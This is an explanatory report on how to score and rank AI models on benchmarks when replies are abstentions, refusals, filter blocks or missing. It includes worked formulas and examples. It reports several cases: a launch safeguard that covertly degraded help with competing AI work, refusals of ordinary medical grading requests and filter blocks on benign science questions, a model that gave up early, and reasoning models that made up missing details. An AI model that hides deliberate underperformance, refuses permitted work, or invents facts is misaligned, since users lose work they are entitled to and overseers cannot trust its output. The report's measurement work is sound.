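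Sometimes a block is the right result. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cybersecurity tasks with the fallback switched off, and reported that the filters prevented it from making any progress. The test was meant to check the filters, so a score of zero was a success. But few graduate science questions are likely to be dangerous, so blocking them mostly makes the product less useful.

An evaluator can serve all these readers by publishing four counts: the total number of tasks, the number blocked, the number that the named model solved by itself, and the number solved with a fallback. Anyone can then calculate the score they need. Readers can do this with Vals AI's figures for SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench. For its other benchmarks, Vals AI gives the scores with and without a fallback but not the number of blocked tasks, so readers can't calculate a score that excludes those tasks.

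### Changing filters and the label "Default Fallback"

A filtered model's score can go out of date when its safeguards change, even if the model stays the same. At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards was designed to make it less effective at helping to develop competing AI models, without telling the user. Two days later, Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and replaced this safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. None of the three rules could have dealt with the original safeguard, because evaluators couldn't tell which replies it had affected.

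Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and then released it again. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional tasks, repeated its evaluation and attributed a large drop in the model's score on its software engineering benchmark, APEX-SWE, to added safeguards.

| Test | Original release | Re-release |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, building integrations | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, diagnosing faults from system records | 69.67% | 50.33% |
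| APEX-Agents, other professional work | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The average of the two APEX-SWE parts fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Almost all of the drop came from the part on diagnosing faults, and the APEX-Agents result was practically unchanged. This pattern fits Mercor's explanation, since a general decline in the model would probably have affected all three tests. Fable 5 still scored 9.5 points higher than Opus 4.8.

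Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to be triggered than Opus 5's. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, fallbacks occurred in 20.9% of trials in Anthropic's test of Fable 5 and 8.6% in Vals AI's test of Fable 5.1. The lower rate is consistent with narrower filters, although the two tests used different settings.

Artificial Analysis now states in a model's name that its score includes a fallback. It lists one model as "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)", where "Max" is the level of reasoning effort. It labels Fable 5.1 "Default Fallback" at all five levels of effort. The new label refers to a setting in which Anthropic chooses the fallback model based on the category of the blocked request. For some categories, Anthropic recommends no fallback, and the refusal stands.

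The old label was more informative because it included the second model's name. Fable 5.1's blocked requests could go to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, and Anthropic can change its recommendations, so two runs with the same label might combine different models. Neither label shows how many answers came from a fallback, but each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so an evaluator can report the exact mix.

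The share of blocked tasks matters most when scores are close. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, the best Fable 5.1 entry has 53 points on the Intelligence Index and the best Opus 5 entry has 51. That two-point lead could disappear if the evaluator counted even a small share of blocked tasks as wrong.

With the fallback switched on, Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 67.2% for Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, the highest at the time. At launch, Fable 5 used its fallback for 9% of the questions on that test. If Fable 5.1 used it equally often, the model itself might have answered as few as 58% of the questions correctly.

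## When a change of rule changes the order of models

Claude Fable 5.1's two-point lead over Opus 5 might disappear if blocked tasks were scored under a different rule. For many such leads, readers can work out from the published tallies whether, and at what point, a change of rule would reverse the order.

### The penalty at which two models change places

Suppose two models take the same test. Model 1 gets C₁ questions right and W₁ wrong, and model 2 gets C₂ right and W₂ wrong. With an error penalty of L, their scores are equal when

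C₁ − L × W₁ = C₂ − L × W₂

Solving for L gives the penalty at which they change places:

L* = (C₁ − C₂) / (W₁ − W₂)

If model 1 has more right answers and more wrong ones, it leads at any penalty below L* and trails at any penalty above it. If it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, it leads at every penalty. For example, when Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA without stating a scoring rule, Gemini 3 Pro got about 71% right and 28% wrong, and GPT-5 got about 49% right and 44% wrong, so no penalty would put GPT-5 ahead. Two models that both answer every question can't change places either, because the one with more right answers must have fewer wrong ones.

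L* also has a simple meaning as a level of confidence. Putting it into the break-even formula, L/(1 + L), gives

(C₁ − C₂) / [(C₁ + W₁) − (C₂ + W₂)]

The numerator is the number of extra right answers model 1 gave, and the denominator is the number of extra questions it answered. Model 1 should therefore rank higher if its extra answers are right often enough for the intended use.

A recent benchmark gives an example with newer models. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, asked models how the land had changed at 56 sites, using decades of raw satellite data. Each model tried each question three times. To answer 78 of the questions, it had to make a map from the images, and 41 of those asked what was on the ground or what had happened there. On these 41, GPT-6 Astra replied that the evidence was insufficient in 58.5% of its runs and was right in 98.0% of the others. GPT-6 Sol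 abstained in only 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the others. Out of 123 runs, that works out at 50 right and 1 wrong for Astra, and 88 right and 25 wrong for Sol. (On the other 37 mapping questions, which asked for measurable quantities, Astra abstained in less than 3% of its runs.)

| Answers more | Abstains more | Extra right answers, per 100 | Extra wrong answers, per 100 | L* | Equivalent confidence |
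|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | 4.6 | 56.0 | 0.08 | 8% |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 14 | 0.86 | 46% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 30.9 | 19.5 | 1.6 | 61% |

The first two rows use the SimpleQA results, and the third uses the 41 *EarthRecord* questions. GPT-6 Sol still leads with a penalty of 1, but not with a penalty of 2.

However, the model that ranks higher under a heavy penalty isn't necessarily more careful. When Astra abstained, it had typically made only two or three tool calls, and in most of those runs it hadn't looked at any images. At L = 2, it would beat Sol partly because it gave up early.

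The L* of 0.86 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 comes from scores rounded to two decimal places, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.93. It also applies only when an evaluator rescores replies that the models gave without knowing the rule, because L* can't predict how the models would change their replies in response to the penalty. When Kalai and colleagues told the models that they would lose one point for an error, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.14, so GPT-5 was ahead at a penalty where the formula puts it behind.

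Leaving out unanswered questions instead of counting them as wrong can also reorder models. Since overall accuracy is coverage times accuracy on answered questions, a model that is less accurate when it answers can still lead overall if

**coverage₁ / coverage₂ > accuracy when answering₂ / accuracy when answering₁**

o4-mini answered 2.6 times as many SimpleQA questions as GPT-5-mini, which was 2.1 times as accurate when it did answer, so the order depends on the rule. In Althoubi's tests on the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B gave an answer in 94% of its runs and Olmo-3-Think-32B in 92%. That is a ratio of 1.02, too small to make up for Olmo's higher accuracy when answering (a ratio of 1.04), and Olmo led under both rules.

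### Missing replies

An abstention is a reply that the model chose to give. An unreadable or lost reply is closer to missing data, because the model may have had the right answer. Suppose M of the N replies are missing. If all of them would have been wrong, accuracy on the whole test would be C/N. If all would have been right, it would be (C + M)/N. So

**C/N ≤ accuracy with no replies missing ≤ (C + M)/N**

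The width of this range is M/N, the share of replies that are missing. A larger test doesn't make it narrower. If a fifth of the replies are missing, the range is 20 points wide whether the test has 100 questions or 100,000.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about why the replies are missing. An evaluator who leaves them out and treats the result as the model's accuracy on the full test assumes that the missing replies would have been right as often as the others. Only the missing replies could confirm this, and the tally doesn't include them.

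A weaker assumption is that the questions with missing answers were no easier than the rest, which lowers the top of the range to C/(C + W), the accuracy on answered questions. There is good evidence for this when a length limit caused the missing answers, since models usually write more on questions they find hard. For Qwen3-8B with 512 tokens of reasoning, the range is then 37% to 99%, and the model scored about 93% with a higher limit.

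With two right answers and 998 missing replies, Gemma-4's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.2% to 100%. Assuming that the missing questions were no easier than the other two doesn't narrow this range, because both readable answers were right. The strong assumption that replies went missing at random, which might be reasonable for a formatting fault, would narrow it only a little, because two right answers out of two are compatible with any accuracy above about 16% at the usual 95% confidence level.

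Without any assumption, one model is certain to be ahead of another only if its lowest possible score is above the other's highest, or

**C₁ > C₂ + M₂**

The replies to CTI-Bench's four-option questions fall far short of this. Gemma-4's accuracy could be from 12.9% to 88.5%, and Llama-3.3's from 24.7% to 87.3%. Leaving out the unreadable replies puts Llama-3.3 ahead by 13 points, but after Berriche and colleagues repaired the pipeline and collected new replies, Gemma-4 was ahead by 9 points.

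When few scores are missing, the range of possible results can show whether they could change the order. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that search Korean policy reports and use a language model to answer questions about them. In one comparison, the grader failed to return a valid score for five of 600 answers. All five came from the same system, on questions where the other system had full marks. On a scale of 0 to 2, the system with missing scores trailed by 0.137 if they were all 0 and by 0.103 if they were all 2. The missing scores therefore couldn't have changed the order, although the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

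### Scoring only the questions that both models answered

Another way to handle missing answers is to compare two models only on the questions that both answered. Neither model then gains by skipping hard questions that the other attempted.

The totals alone don't show which model did better on the questions both answered. In the invented example at the start, model A answered all 100 questions and got 60 right, while model B answered 70 and got 55 right. On those 70 questions, A could have got anywhere from 30 to 60 right, or 43% to 86%, while B got 78.6%. Either model could be ahead, and only question-by-question results would show which.

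Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, used the method to compare language models that act as graders. They gave each grader the same item twice, with the instructions worded differently, and scored it on how often its verdict stayed the same, whether or not the verdict was correct. One task was to choose the more relevant of two medical passages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of these requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

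The three models had graded different items, but this evidently didn't explain the differences in their results. When Bellibatlu and colleagues recalculated the results on the 187 of 250 items that all three had graded under both wordings, no result changed by more than 0.01.

Their method also calls for a punitive figure alongside the common-ground one, in which every refusal counts as a disagreement. A comparison restricted to answered items would miss cases where rewording an instruction makes a model refuse. They also calculated the widest possible range for Sonnet's agreement, from 0.486 if all 130 pairs of verdicts with a refusal counted as disagreements to 0.746 if they all counted as agreements.

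Comparing graders only on the items they all scored hides refusals. A grader that refuses a quarter of medical requests can look as good as one that refuses none. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that items on the most sensitive topics are the most likely to be dropped, and a user who needs a grader for medical texts would care about those items.

The questions that both models answered may also be easier than the rest. In *EarthRecord*, Claude Opus 5.5 was right in all three runs on 81% of the questions about what is on the ground or what happened there. On the questions that GPT-6 Astra declined every time, Opus was right in all three runs on slightly less than half. Comparing the models only on questions they both answered would remove those harder questions and leave out much of what Opus can do.

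With three or more models, the results can even go round in a circle. In this invented test, each model gets one question right, gets one wrong and abstains on one:

| Question | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Abstains | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
| 3 | Abstains | Right | Wrong |

X beats Y on the one question they both answered, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Using only questions that all the models answered would avoid the circle, but there are none here. On a real leaderboard, the shared set would shrink every time someone added a model that abstains a lot, and the order of the other models could change even though their replies had not.

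### Questions where abstaining is right

On the tests considered so far, a perfect model would answer every question. Some tests also include unanswerable questions, and the right response to these is to say that they can't be answered. How two models rank can then depend on how many of these questions the test contains.

Suppose model 1 leads by d on answerable questions and trails by u on unanswerable ones. If a share s of the test is unanswerable, its overall lead is (1 − s)d − su. This is zero when

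**s = d / (d + u)**

Khoeurn and colleagues tested systems on 90 questions whose answers were in their collection of reports and 10 whose answers weren't. System F, the simplest, was instructed to say when the retrieved text didn't contain the answer. System A had a different prompt and an extra step to pick out the best passages. On a scale of 0 to 2, A scored 0.100 higher than F on the 90 answerable questions but 0.037 lower on all 100.

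Together, those two results imply that A trailed by about 1.27 on the ten unanswerable questions. F declined all ten in every run and earned full marks for them. But it lost marks elsewhere because it also declined 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable questions, and for about half of those it had retrieved at least some of the evidence.

The order reverses when 7.3% of the questions are unanswerable, according to the formula. A would have led very slightly with seven such questions in 100, and F would have with eight. The researchers chose ten, and they say their mix of questions isn't an estimate of what users ask.

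Neither order is well established, because the 95% interval for A's lead includes zero both on the answerable questions (−0.063 to 0.267) and on all of them (−0.213 to 0.140). The mix of questions also affected a result that looked firmer. The full system, which adds planning and checking steps, led F by 0.141 on the answerable questions, with an interval that excluded zero, so a paper that reported only this figure could have claimed an improvement. On all 100 questions, however, the lead fell to 0.060 and the interval included zero.

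The effect can be much larger when half the test is unanswerable. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each in two versions. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both offered the option "I abstain from answering", which was the only correct choice when the right answer was missing.

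| | ChatGPT Astra | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the right answer was an option | about 34% | about 58% |
| Correct (abstained) when it wasn't | 74.1% | 2.1% |
| Both versions together | 54.1% | 29.8% |

The first row is calculated from the other published figures. Sol would have scored higher if fewer than about a quarter of the questions had lacked a right answer.

Astra's high score is weak evidence that it could tell when the right answer was missing. It abstained on 63.0% of the questions that included the right answer, only 11 percentage points less often than on those that didn't. A program that always abstained would score 50% on this test and beat seven of the eight models. Wilcox and colleagues therefore advise looking at how often a model abstains and how much that changes when the right answer is removed. No Arctic scientists reviewed the questions, which passed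 only automated checks, so some answers marked correct may be wrong.

A few unanswerable questions can change the order of closely matched models. *EarthRecord* has 226 answerable questions and 12 with too little satellite data to support a conclusion. On the answerable ones, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 80.8% of runs and GPT-6.1 Terra in 78.2%. On the other 12, Gemini correctly abstained in 5 of 36 runs and Terra in all 36. Over all 238 questions, Terra leads by about 79% to 77%.

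Most benchmarks have no unanswerable questions, so they can't detect when a model gets worse at recognising them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg, without stating the dog's weight. The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model did not give a definite answer.

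One study compared two open models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and the reasoning models often made up information missing from the question. One of them, s1, was more accurate than its base model on answerable mathematics and science questions, so a benchmark with only answerable questions would have shown only the improvement. But the 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and the small language model used to identify abstentions classified 88% of a hand-checked sample correctly.

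*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in open models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions had a wider gap between answering and abstaining than the versions without reasoning training. They often detected that something was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but carried on anyway. Training four small models with a reward that discouraged this improved abstention by 14.7% on average, and the models kept their ability to answer.

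Some current commercial models no longer seem to have much trouble with questions that the evidence can't answer. In *EarthRecord*, ten of the twelve models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs where the evidence was insufficient. But the answer form offered "insufficient evidence" for every question, and that reminder may have helped. Several of the same models also abstained on many questions they could have answered, which a test with only unanswerable questions would not reveal.

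### What evaluators should publish

Readers can apply these calculations only if the evaluator publishes enough detail.

| What a reader may want to do | What the evaluator needs to publish |
|---|---|
| Apply another penalty or calculate L* | Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each model |
| Find the range for missing replies | Separate counts of refused, blocked, cut-off, unreadable and lost replies |
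| Compare models on common ground | Each model's outcome on each question |
| Change the mix of questions | Separate tallies for answerable and unanswerable questions |
| Judge whether a limit affected the score | The limits on length, time and retries |
| Grade the replies again | The stored replies, the answer key and the grader's instructions |

The tally should count each outcome separately, because combining them can suggest the wrong cause. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 replies on the medical task in *JudgeSense*, 583 gave a verdict, 249 were refusals and 168 were unreadable. A program that counted refusals as unreadable replies would report that the model failed to follow the format 41.7% of the time. Excluding refusals, the failure rate was 22.4%.

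Companies also label refusals differently. Anthropic's interface returns "refusal", Google's returns "SAFETY" or "RECITATION", and others return "content_filter". A program that recognises only Anthropic's label would miss all refusals by other companies' models. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore save the original label with every reply.

A report that gives the grader's instructions also needs to describe everything else the grader sees. Khoeurn and colleagues had the same 100 answers graded twice, once with a record of the system's own checks on them and once without. Five of the scores differed, and all five were higher when the grader could see the record. On the answerable questions, the average was 1.544 with the record and 1.500 without it.

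How the evaluator identifies abstentions matters just as much. In the Korean study, the grader's yes-or-no judgment about whether a system had declined an unanswerable question matched the human reviewers in only 45 of 80 cases. A simple rule based on key phrases and length matched them in 67. Moon recommends that evaluators state how they classified abstentions and check important comparisons with a second validated method.

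Stored replies are the most valuable item on the list because they allow corrections that nobody anticipated. Berriche and colleagues point out that rescoring the same replies isolates the exact effect of a new scoring rule, whereas running the models again can also change the replies. Bellibatlu and colleagues released all 31,194 of their call records, with the settings and model identifier for each.

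Some evaluators can't publish the replies because doing so would give away private test questions. They can still publish a table that lists each question by number and shows each model's outcome on it. Readers can then apply a different penalty, find the range of scores possible given the missing replies, or compare models on the same questions, but they can't check whether the grader was right.
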